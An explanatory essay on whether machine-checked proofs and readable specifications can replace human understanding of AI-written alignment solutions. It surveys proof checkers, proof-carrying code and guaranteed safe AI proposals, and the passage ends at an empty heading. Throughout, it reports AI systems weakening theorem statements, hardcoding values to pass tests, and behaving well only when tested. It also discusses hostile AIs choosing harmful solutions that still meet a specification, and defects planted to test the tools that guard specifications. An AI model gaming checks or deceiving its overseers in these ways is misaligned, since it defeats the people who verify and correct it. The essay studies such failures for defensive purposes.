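# Machine-checked proofs and readable specifications in place of understanding AI-written alignment solutions

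## What a machine-checked proof is and what its reader must trust

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. An alignment solution is a method, program or trained system that is claimed to do this. An AI may one day produce one that is too long or too strange for people to understand. One proposal is for the AI to also provide a formal specification, which states in a mathematical language what the solution must or must not do, and a proof that the solution meets it. A person would read the specification, check the proof with a small program, and then decide whether to rely on the solution even though nobody understands it.

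Programmers have begun to work this way on a smaller scale. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a first-hand account by a developer who works on a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. An AI agent took about four days to write a 7,800-line proof that one stage of the translation is correct, whereas a comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer thinks users of such software have to trust only the specification and the program that checks the proof.

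### Statements, proofs and checkers

A proof in a mathematics journal is mostly prose. Its author skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, and readers judge for themselves whether the argument holds. A formal proof leaves nothing to fill in. Its language has a grammar so exact that a program can tell whether a string of symbols is a statement at all, and every step has to follow one of a short list of rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, fit the rules of ordinary predicate logic into a single figure. One rule allows the step from "A and B" to "A". Another allows the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B", and two uses of it make a small proof:

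1. A implies B (assumption)
2. B implies C (assumption)
3. A (assumption)
4. B (from lines 3 and 1)
5. C (from lines 4 and 2)

A program checks line 4 by looking up lines 3 and 1 and comparing their shape with the rule. The comparison is the same whatever A, B and C stand for. The theorem statement is that C follows from the three assumptions. The full list of steps is the proof object, and the program that accepts or rejects it is the proof checker, or kernel.

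Lean and Rocq (until recently Coq) are two widely used proof assistants, each with its own formal language and kernel. Their users, human or AI, rarely write proof objects by hand. They write a script of instructions such as "argue by induction" or "simplify", and search programs called tactics expand the script into a proof object. Tactics can be complex and contain mistakes without making the proof less trustworthy, because the kernel checks only the proof object they produce.

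Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A program could try all possible proofs in order of length and would eventually find one if it existed. But it might run forever on an unprovable statement, and there would be no general way to know when to stop it. Checking whether a given text proves a given statement, however, is decidable, as Barendregt and Wiedijk put it, because the text has finitely many lines and each line either fits a rule or does not.

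The Dutch mathematician de Bruijn, in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, compared a proof checker with a program that reads the record of a chess game and looks for illegal moves. The chess program tracks the position on the board, but a proof checker has no numbers or shapes to test a statement against. It has only the text so far and the rules for adding to it. This is why a checker can handle statements about infinitely many objects, and why it cannot detect that a statement means something other than what its author intended.

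### The de Bruijn criterion

De Bruijn developed Automath at Eindhoven from 1967 onwards. His goal, as he describes it in *The design of Automath*, was a framework for expressing mathematical theories so that a computer can verify them. In an early test of whether this was practical, van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into about 500 pages of Automath. He followed Landau in every detail, and the computers of the 1970s could check the result.

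A checker is itself a program, and programs contain errors. De Bruijn's answer was that the checker can be small even when the proof is enormous, since it only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a few rules. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a sceptic can check its proofs independently, with a program small enough to read or to write afresh. Some early systems fell far short of this. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, repeats J Moore's remark that for years a doubter would have done better to read all the proofs that the prover NQTHM had checked than to read NQTHM itself, because the code was longer.

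Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, took a different approach. Proof objects fill up memory, and the machine that ran the first version could address little more than a megabyte. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that Milner therefore designed the next version to keep theorems and discard their proofs. The programming language treats "theorem" as a special data type, and only the functions that implement the logical rules can create data of that type. No other part of the program can make a theorem, even if it is badly written. But because no proof remains for an outsider to check, a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran.

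A stored proof object is useful when the proof comes from an untrusted AI, because the recipient can recheck it on another machine with another checker. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes a second complete checker for Lean, which is 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official one and can recheck the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. To guard against bugs in any one kernel, the Lean Kernel Arena runs competing checkers on a shared set of tests, including faulty proofs that a sound checker should reject.

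### Is it a theorem, and what theorem is it?

Pollack imagines receiving computer files that are said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient can doubt whether the files hold a correct derivation in the stated logic ("Is it a theorem?") and whether the formula at the end of the derivation really is Fermat's Last Theorem ("What theorem is it?"). A machine can answer the first question but not the second, because the second requires comparing the formula with something that exists only in people's informal understanding. Engineers make much the same distinction between verification, which is showing that a system meets its formal specification, and validation, which is finding out whether the specification matches what people meant.

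To know what was proved, a reader needs to read the theorem's statement, any assumptions it rests on, and every definition it uses, including the definitions those depend on. The reader can skip the lemmas and auxiliary definitions inside the proof, of which there may be thousands, because the checker has already confirmed that the proof uses them correctly.

Pollack was replying to Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem gradually, through a social process among mathematicians, whereas they can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed that the social process matters but denied that machine-checked proofs fall outside it. Many people can read the same small checker, run other checkers on the same files and argue over the theorem's statement. They then understand the mechanism that checks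 the proof, and believe the proof indirectly. The alignment proposal likewise has people understand the checking mechanism instead of the AI-written solution.

Pollack also held that a formal theorem is no harder to interpret than a conventional one. That seems right for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its formal statement is hardly different from the ordinary one and mathematicians agree about whole numbers and powers. Paulson is warier about real-world problems, since a formal definition never fits the world exactly. His example is computer security, where researchers have often set up their formal models in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted. A proof that an AI is safe is much more like the security case than like Fermat's Last Theorem.

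### Proof-carrying code

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a similar division of labour for computers that receive programs from untrusted sources. Running a foreign program inside the core of an operating system is fast, but a single stray write to memory can damage everything else there. In Necula's scheme, the recipient first publishes a safety policy that lists the operations a foreign program may perform and the conditions on each. The producer then writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.

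When the package arrives, the recipient's machine computes a logical formula from the delivered code. A proof of this formula shows that the code obeys the policy, so the machine only has to check that the enclosed proof proves it. A proof about a different program is useless, because the formula comes from the code that will actually run. If someone alters the code on the way, the proof will usually fail the check, and if it still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

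Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic an application needs. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further checks. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs, work that AI systems have recently begun to take over.

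In one respect, the alignment proposal is laxer than Necula's scheme, where the producer has no say in the policy. An AI that supplies the specification as well as the proof has a say in what counts as success, so the recipient must compensate by reading the specification carefully. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes weaken a theorem statement, without announcing it, to make the proof easier. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the user write the theorem statement in a separate trusted file and then use a tool to confirm that the submitted proof proves that statement.

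Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, measured how much the recipient of a proof must still trust. They built the smallest useful checker they could for programs on the Sparc processor, which left 2,668 lines to trust. The checking program took up 803 lines. The other 1,865 held the axioms and the definitions behind the word "safe", and 1,465 of those described how the processor decodes each instruction and what the instruction does to registers and memory. This description is a small world model, a mathematical account of a system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The world model was nearly twice as long as the checking program, even though "safe" meant only that a program would never execute an illegal instruction or touch memory outside its own range.

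### A sorting program

Suppose an AI delivers a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, with this specification and a proof:

*For every list L, sort(L) is in ascending order.*

The kernel accepts the proof, but the program ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list is in ascending order because it contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the proof is correct. Rechecking the proof with other kernels would give the same result.

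A second clause can require the output to contain exactly the input's items. This rules out the empty-list program, because its output for the input 3, 1 lacks both numbers. If the logic is consistent, no proof exists that the program meets the new specification, and a sound kernel will reject every attempt. The AI has to deliver a different program and a longer proof. *Week 9*, a set of course notes that works through the example in Lean, gives the two-clause specification in four lines. The proof that a simple sorting method satisfies it takes about sixty lines, which a reader who trusts the kernel can skip.

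The four lines do need care. One way to define "contains exactly the input's items" is that every number in the input appears in the output, and the reverse. A program that turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 passes that test. The tutorial for the verification language F\*, F\*'s *Case Study* on the Quicksort method, starts from this weak version on purpose and then repairs it by counting occurrences:

*For every list L, sort(L) is in ascending order, and every number n occurs as often in sort(L) as in L.*

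The repair adds a definition of counting. If that definition always gave zero, the second clause would hold for any two lists, and the empty-list program would pass again, even though the specification reads well in English. Pollack's advice to follow the definitions all the way down is meant for cases like this.

With a correct count, the specification completely determines the output, because a list of whole numbers has only one ascending arrangement. How the program works then makes no difference to the answer, and the proposal works best in cases like this. But the specification constrains only the answer, and leaves out other properties such as running time. A program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ascending one would satisfy it, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements.

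Real specifications have gaps of the same sort. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the proof assistant's chief architect, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gibibyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of that form. The converted library also had to pass a test suite.

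### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what its reader thinks it means. For an alignment solution it would include the following:

- The proof checker, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware that run it. The software that displays the theorem belongs here too, since a reader sees only what it prints.
- The logic and its axioms. A single bad axiom can make every statement provable, false ones included. Lean will list the axioms behind a theorem on request. Three are standard, and any others call for an explanation.
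- The definitions that the specification uses, directly or through other definitions, like the count in the sorting example.
- The specification itself, which can be precise, true of the solution and still weaker than what people wanted.
- The world model. A theorem about sorted lists needs next to none and the Sparc checker needed 1,465 lines. An AI that acts among people would need a description of those people and of what its actions do to them.
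- The match between the object in the theorem and the object in use. A proof about one version of a program does not cover the next version. Necula's recipient deals with part of this by computing the formula from the delivered code. Underneath the code there is still a physical machine, and whether it behaves as its formal model predicts is, as Pollack points out, a matter for physics and experiment.

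## The case for relying on the specification and the checker alone

A leading plan for aligning AI systems more capable than people is to give AI agents more and more of the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and some of their solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as a correct answer, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Proving a mathematical result is crisp, while deciding whether an AI is aligned is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues seek a remedy in better training and oversight of the agents. Advocates of machine-checked proofs would instead make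 as much of the task crisp as they can, and leave people to judge whether the theorem is the right one to prove.

### Proof-carrying code for advanced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend Necula's proof-carrying code to AI systems that match or exceed human intelligence. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. AI would do most of this work, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They would allow AI "to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

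Secure hardware would enforce the rule. A computer chip would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser or a drone would check such a proof before acting. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) addressed the worry that the AI, the tool it builds and the proof might all be "way too long for any human to be able to comprehend". He answered that verifying a proof is much easier than finding one, just as confirming that an object is a needle is easier than finding it in a haystack. A checker for Metamath, a simple formal language for mathematics, takes about 350 lines of Python.

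Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs in use would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A neural network would learn from data, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code. Tegmark's example is a small network that his group trained to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the group proved in the verification language Dafny that the method works for all numbers, including those outside the training data.

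### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to describe what several such proposals had in common in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one whose safety guarantee comes from three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier provides evidence, such as a proof that others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

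Without a world model, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs, as the sorting specification did. It can require that a list be in order, but not that a chatbot's advice leave nobody worse off, because that depends on what people do with the advice. If the world model has no variable for people's health, the specification cannot forbid harm to their health. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, to include too many possibilities rather than too few.

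Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview, that this world model is best thought of as separate from the AI's own internal picture of the world. The guarantee refers to the world model that the verifier uses, whether the AI has a detailed picture of the world, a poor one or none.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Most of the lower levels are forms of testing. A level 9 verifier establishes an upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. A footnote waives this requirement when the proof is formal. People then "need not understand the system or proof", only the verifier's code, which can be a few hundred lines long.

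According to the paper, people must be able to trust the world model and the specification, although the footnote, read alone, seems to say that they need to understand only the checker. They would still be spared a great deal, because the guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the AI.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned these components into a workflow for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). At its centre is a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets an autonomous system act only within agreed limits. It works roughly as follows:

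1. AI models help experts to write a world model and a safety specification. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. Another AI trains the autonomous system, favouring versions that are easy to verify.
3. A further AI searches for a proof certificate, which contains enough information for a simple algorithm to confirm that the system meets the specification.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. The system goes into use only if the checker accepts it.

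The certificate has to establish a statement of this form, in which *I* is a possibly infinite set of starting conditions:

*For every starting condition C in I, the probability that the system's behaviour from C is unsafe is at most p.*

Dalrymple's sample definition of "unsafe" compares the AI's actions with doing nothing:

*The probability that someone comes to harm when the AI acts, and would not have come to harm had it done nothing, is less than 1 in 10,000.*

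Suppose the AI controls a hospital's drug pumps and the world model contains a million equally likely scenarios. Patients come to harm in 500 of them, but in 450 of those the same patients would have come to harm with the AI idle. The remaining 50 are below the limit of 100 in a million, so the system passes, though it would fail without the comparison to an idle AI.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* calls the world model the "root of trust" for the certification, so teams of people have to audit it, and it has to be written in a language they understand. The second version of the thesis explains that the programme has since turned towards tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts.

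### The scheme for an alignment solution

Let S be an alignment solution that an AI has produced, F a formal specification, M a world model and P a proof object. The theorem is:

*In world model M, S meets specification F.*

The AI supplies S and P. People read F, M and every definition that F or M uses, and a program checks that P proves the theorem. If S is a finished system, F describes what that system does, but if S is a training method, F has to constrain every system the method could produce, which is a much stronger requirement.

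If all goes well, nobody has to understand:

- how S works, including its code and any trained weights
- the scientific or mathematical discoveries behind S
- the steps of P
- how the AI arrived at S and P, or what its motives were

Everything else in the trusted base, including F and M, still needs human scrutiny.

A version of this scheme already works for some software. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write programs that check the answers of automated solvers, which decide whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. A human stated what each program was for and reviewed its specification, which the agents writing the program could not then change. Every program came with a list of what its user still had to trust. Philipp notes that freezing a specification protects it from tampering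 but does not make it correct. These programs also need very little in the way of M, since they only read files and report a verdict.

### Proofs from hostile authors

Most evidence about an AI is less useful if the AI may be deceptive. It could misreport its goals, behave well only when tested, or bias its safety research. A proof checker's result depends only on the text of the proof and the theorem, so Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) treats a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a checker that is not an AI.

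Philipp tested this by planting the kinds of defects a cheating agent might introduce. The verified checkers stopped every attack. The surrounding tools, which guard the specifications and look for gaps in the proofs, let attacks through in six places, which Philipp then repaired. So the argument depends on both a sound checker and a theorem statement that the AI cannot alter.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that companies or states that distrust each other could also check the same certificate, much as inspections let the parties to nuclear treaties confirm each other's compliance. The rivals would first have to agree on F and M.

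A hostile AI, however, chooses S as well as P. Many solutions may meet F, and a hostile AI could search among them for the most damaging one and still supply a valid proof. F therefore has to exclude every harmful solution, including those that no honest designer would think of. The final sorting specification did this for the output, because it allowed only one answer for each list. A specification for an AI that acts among people would allow far more possible behaviors.

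### Every case in the world model

Developers usually look for unsafe behaviour by giving an AI a set of test questions or by asking skilled users to provoke it. These methods can reveal problems but can't show that there are none. Dalrymple and colleagues report that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

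Even a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of doing this, so the record doesn't show that the car probably fails less often. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Test results are weaker evidence still when an AI can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

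A proof covers every case in M, including the ones that nobody thought to test. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) contrasts this with a C compiler, written by AI agents, that contained fixed values only to pass its tests. De Moura argues that an AI can learn to beat any fixed set of tests, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed". That is true of the proof, but the specification can still be gamed, as the sorting program that always returned an empty list showed.

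The system must also meet its specification in the real world, which M may describe wrongly. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if M is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in M will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but below 1 per cent for 50,000. A good world model is therefore most useful over short periods, and they suggest limiting how long a system may run before it needs new verification. They also propose monitoring for signs that M is wrong and switching to a backup system when they appear. More broadly, they argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

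### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of highly capable AI. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true under every interpretation of them. They apply this to computers, which have a finite number of states. If a safety property of such a system has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find it.

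Every safe finite system with a complete formal description has a proof of its safety, but the proof may be far too long to find or store. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, and without a shortcut the proof may have to go through them one by one. For safe programs with no limit on their memory or running time, a proof may not exist at all. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that, in any one formal theory of the relevant kind, some true statements about safety have no proof.

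Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. But without a proof, people still have no guarantee against an adversary that is better than they are at finding flaws. They could reject any S that comes without a proof and ask for another. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend creating code and proof together for this reason, and the ARIA thesis proposes training systems to be easy to verify. Both plans assume that some solution is capable enough to be useful and simple enough to have a proof of manageable length.

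### Keeping pace with AI output

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of the operating system kernel seL4, whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. AI is now quickly reducing that work. Tegmark (2025), in his later talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems given only a specification produced verified code for 82 per cent of test problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. A year later, Philipp's agents had built checkers that accepted more than 15,000 proofs from one type of solver.

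A proof is easier to find if it can be broken into parts. In Tegmark and Omohundro's simplified picture, a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidates doubles with each additional symbol, reaching about 1.1 trillion at length 40. If the proof splits into two independent halves of length 20, there are only about 2.1 million candidates to try. Checking a proof takes far less computation still, because the Metamath checker's running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

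Human review does not scale like this, so an AI that produces a thousand times as much code would overwhelm its reviewers. Under the proposal, reviewers' work depends on the length of F and M, however long S and P become. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people could reuse specifications and verification methods from one AI system to the next. Each new system would then take less work to verify, and developers would have less reason to skip verification.

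These savings depend on F and M changing more slowly than S. If each new solution acts in a new setting or creates new kinds of risk, people will have to read new specifications and world models, and the work will again go only as fast as they can read. Kleppmann expects defining the specification to become the hard part, but he considers this progress because specifications are much easier to write than proofs. His examples, like Tegmark's and Philipp's figures, come from software whose surroundings are easy to describe.

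### Short statements and long arguments

Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, presents formal methods as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that is too extensive or difficult for people to check directly. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) sums up the division of labour as "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." For example, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages and few people can follow it, but the theorem's statement is short.

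*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026), a follow-up post, compares this approach with using language models to judge proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. On QEDBench, a benchmark that took more than 1,000 hours of expert grading, the models were too lenient and gave credit for authoritative-looking typesetting. Asking several models may not help, since they can all be wrong together, whereas a kernel's verdict does not depend on training. Once the kernel has checked the proof, the judge only has to answer Pollack's question, "What theorem is it?" Miranda adds that AI agents mostly cannot yet write theorems that cover everything a program is supposed to do.

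The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short partly because mathematicians already share the definitions behind it. The proposal can save people much work only if F and M together are far easier to understand than S and P. Miranda thinks most of what people care about, even love, can be expressed mathematically, and calls this a "hot take". But expressing something mathematically can still take thousands of pages. Miranda also concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

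Dalrymple and colleagues offer a better reason to expect M to be simpler than S. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and a description of an AI's surroundings may likewise be easier to understand than the AI's way of acting in them. Chess suits this argument because its rules are complete and fit on a few pages. For an AI that acts among people, the comparison holds only if M can leave out most of what makes people complicated.

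## The case that people must then understand the specification and the world model instead

Even if the proof checker never makes a mistake, the proposal still depends on the specification (F) and the world model (M) being right. Critics argue that judging these may be as hard as judging the solution itself. Parts of this argument are almost fifty years old.

### Proofs as messages

Pollack's defence of machine-checked proofs was a reply to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, who restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and they find errors as they do so. This can be slow. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists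 announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

A proof checker would have helped in that dispute. If the logic is consistent, a sound checker cannot accept proofs of both a statement and its negation. If both proofs had passed, the groups would have known to look for a difference in their definitions.

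But a checker can't determine whether the definitions are the right ones. Mathematicians find that out by using a theorem. As De Millo and colleagues note, mathematicians reformulated Euler's formula for solids (corners minus edges plus faces equals two) for almost two hundred years before its statement settled. The formula fits on one line, but it took that long to work out which solids it holds for. A new formal definition of harm would not have been through such a long period of use and revision.

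In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), the journal's collection of readers' replies, Joshua Turner argued that a machine-readable specification is a second program, about as long as the first and just as prone to errors. A verifier can then show only that the two agree, and both may differ from what the customer wanted. Turner was wrong about the length in some cases, because a specification only has to describe the right answer, while a program has to contain a method for finding it. This is why four lines were enough to specify sorting. But if the requirement is a long list of particulars, as in a tax code, the specification will be long too.

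Another reader, Richard Hill, considered errors in the specification more serious than bugs. Testing finds bugs, and they are usually easy to fix, but a program built to a mistaken specification may need an extensive rewrite. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, in which enhancements for users took 40 per cent of maintenance time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17 per cent. Hill observed that users notice specification errors very quickly. Noticing errors quickly helps with business software, but much less with an AI whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

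Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who had written a dissenting *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later said De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions about verification. He thought they had compared sensible engineering that ignored verification with the most naive form of verification. Most of the critics below avoid this mistake, since they want formal proofs as one safeguard among several.

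### Correct proofs about insecure systems

In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, took examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a large number, which cryptographers assume is hard but have not proved to be. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system would be much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover attackers who could do this. Security proofs also usually leave out the physical computer, and attackers have broken some systems by analysing its power use.

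Muehlhauser's other example is a digital signature scheme that researchers easily broke because its four-page security proof contained an error. A proof checker could have caught that error. It would not have revealed Rivest's attack or the leak through power consumption, because in those cases the fault was in what the theorem left out.

Muehlhauser expected "friendliness", MIRI's term for the safety of a very capable AI, to be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy. He still wanted proofs, and summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", adding that it definitely would not work without a proof.

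### From the world model to the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a similar point about guaranteed safe AI in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can connect the specification to the implementation, but gaps remain between the properties people care about and the specification, and between the implementation and reality. In his view, the combination of world model, specification and verifier has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people did threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or would not happen. But threat modelling does not avoid the difficulty, because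 it requires much the same knowledge of the world.

The gap between M and the world consists of several separate problems, and supporters of provable safety have at least partial answers to most of them.

A proof gives a guarantee about a description of the world, and for anything complicated that description will be approximate and soon out of date. Supporters reply that engineers' models of bridges are approximate too, yet engineers know the models' limits and their bridges stand for generations. But building rules assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses, just as a hostile AI could search for a harmful solution that meets the formal specification.

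The most worrying dangers are among the hardest to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and even a true statement can mislead out of context. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Supporters of such proofs suggest proving something narrower, for example that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences that a public authority has approved. The authority must then judge which sequences are safe, which requires understanding the biology.

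Even a perfect model needs a description of the present, and nobody can measure a human brain in enough detail to simulate it. But a proof doesn't require a simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far an ideal spring can ever stretch, given only an upper limit on its starting energy. Dalrymple's certificates likewise cover a whole set of starting conditions. It is unclear, however, whether people or large neural networks obey any law as simple and useful as conservation of energy.

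AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, but writing F and M is a different task. Experts have worked for decades without producing a complete model of human biology, and an AI that only matched them might not produce one soon. An AI far more capable than those experts might, but it could be the kind of AI that people need protection from. Supporters expect AI to translate textbooks and engineering manuals into formal languages (autoformalisation), but people would still have to check the translations and fill in whatever the books leave out.

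Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the program at the other end is the one the proof describes. Supporters propose hardware that detects tampering and signed records of where each component came from. These would help but would also enlarge the trusted base.

The replies are strongest when F is narrow. A theorem about a synthesiser's approval check needs only a small world model, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by safety.

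### Whether safety can be specified

In *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, Quinn Dougherty considers three possible futures for the attempt to specify safe AI:

- **Formally specifiable safety:** people write down what a safe AI is, and then find a version that a computer can work with.
- **Informally specifiable safety:** people write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but no version that a computer can work with is possible.
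- **Nonspecifiable safety:** people never manage to write it down.

The proposal needs the first of these. Dougherty admits that the line between formal and informal may only reflect the state of the tools. In practice, a specification that takes ten times too much engineering effort is as useless as one that no computer could ever handle.

Dougherty's test case is a theorem that Stuart Russell would eventually like to prove. Roughly, the theorem is that a machine of a certain design will, with very high probability, act in a way whose value for humans is very close to the best that any equally capable machine could achieve. Before a checker could accept a proof of this, someone would have to define value for humans and decide what counts as "very high" and "very close".

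People might be able to formally specify some parts of safety but not others. For example, they might specify that an AI must not alter its own code, yet never manage to specify that it must not manipulate them. Dougherty also notes that some researchers expect disaster to come from the combined effects of many systems whose aims are slightly wrong. If they are right, implementing each system without error may not help much.

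### The argument step by step

The critics' case comes down to this:

1. A checked proof gives people confidence that the solution S meets F in M, and in nothing further.
2. What people want is for S to act acceptably in the real world.
3. The theorem supports this only if F excludes everything that people would find unacceptable and M includes everything that could bring it about.
4. No proof can establish that F and M do so, because neither people's intentions nor the world itself is a formal object.
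5. People therefore have to judge F and M for themselves, which they can do only if they understand them.
6. This takes the understanding that the proof was meant to spare them.

The first step supports much of the proposal. MIRI quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. If the checker is sound, the length of the AI's proof therefore adds no doubt, and the remaining doubts are about F and M.

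Step 4 also holds, because although people can prove that F implies some simpler statement, they then have to judge that statement. Step 5 is a little too strong, since people can gain some confidence in a world model without fully understanding it, by comparing its predictions with what happens.

The argument is weakest at step 6. The proof was meant to spare people from understanding S and the proof itself, which are different objects from F and M. Suppose experts would need a hundred person-years to understand S but only five to understand F and M. The proof would then save ninety-five. The critics' conclusion holds in full only if F and M are as hard to understand as S. Anyone who judged S by reading it would also need some idea of what is acceptable and how the world works, so some of the effort spent on F and M would be needed anyway.

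The specification and the world model are sometimes far easier to understand than the AI-written solution, as the rules of chess are easier to understand than a strategy for playing it well. In those cases, the proposal reduces how much people need to understand, as well as changing what they need to understand.

For an AI that acts among people, F and M could easily become as opaque as S. If nobody can define harm, F might rely on a neural network trained to recognise it, and people would have to trust that network instead. A crude M is easier to read but can make it harder to prove that a useful system is safe. It could err towards too many possibilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and allow that people might do anything with a piece of advice. Hardly any useful adviser would then pass, because someone could misuse almost any advice.

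People who can't read S also lose a way to find mistakes in F. A programmer who glanced at the code of the empty-list sorting program would have seen that its specification was incomplete, but someone who read only the specification might have missed this.

But writing F can itself improve understanding. In a comment on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a software testing researcher argues that writing safety properties in code helps clear up confusion even without proofs. A computer can then also search for counterexamples.

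### Knowing that it works and knowing why

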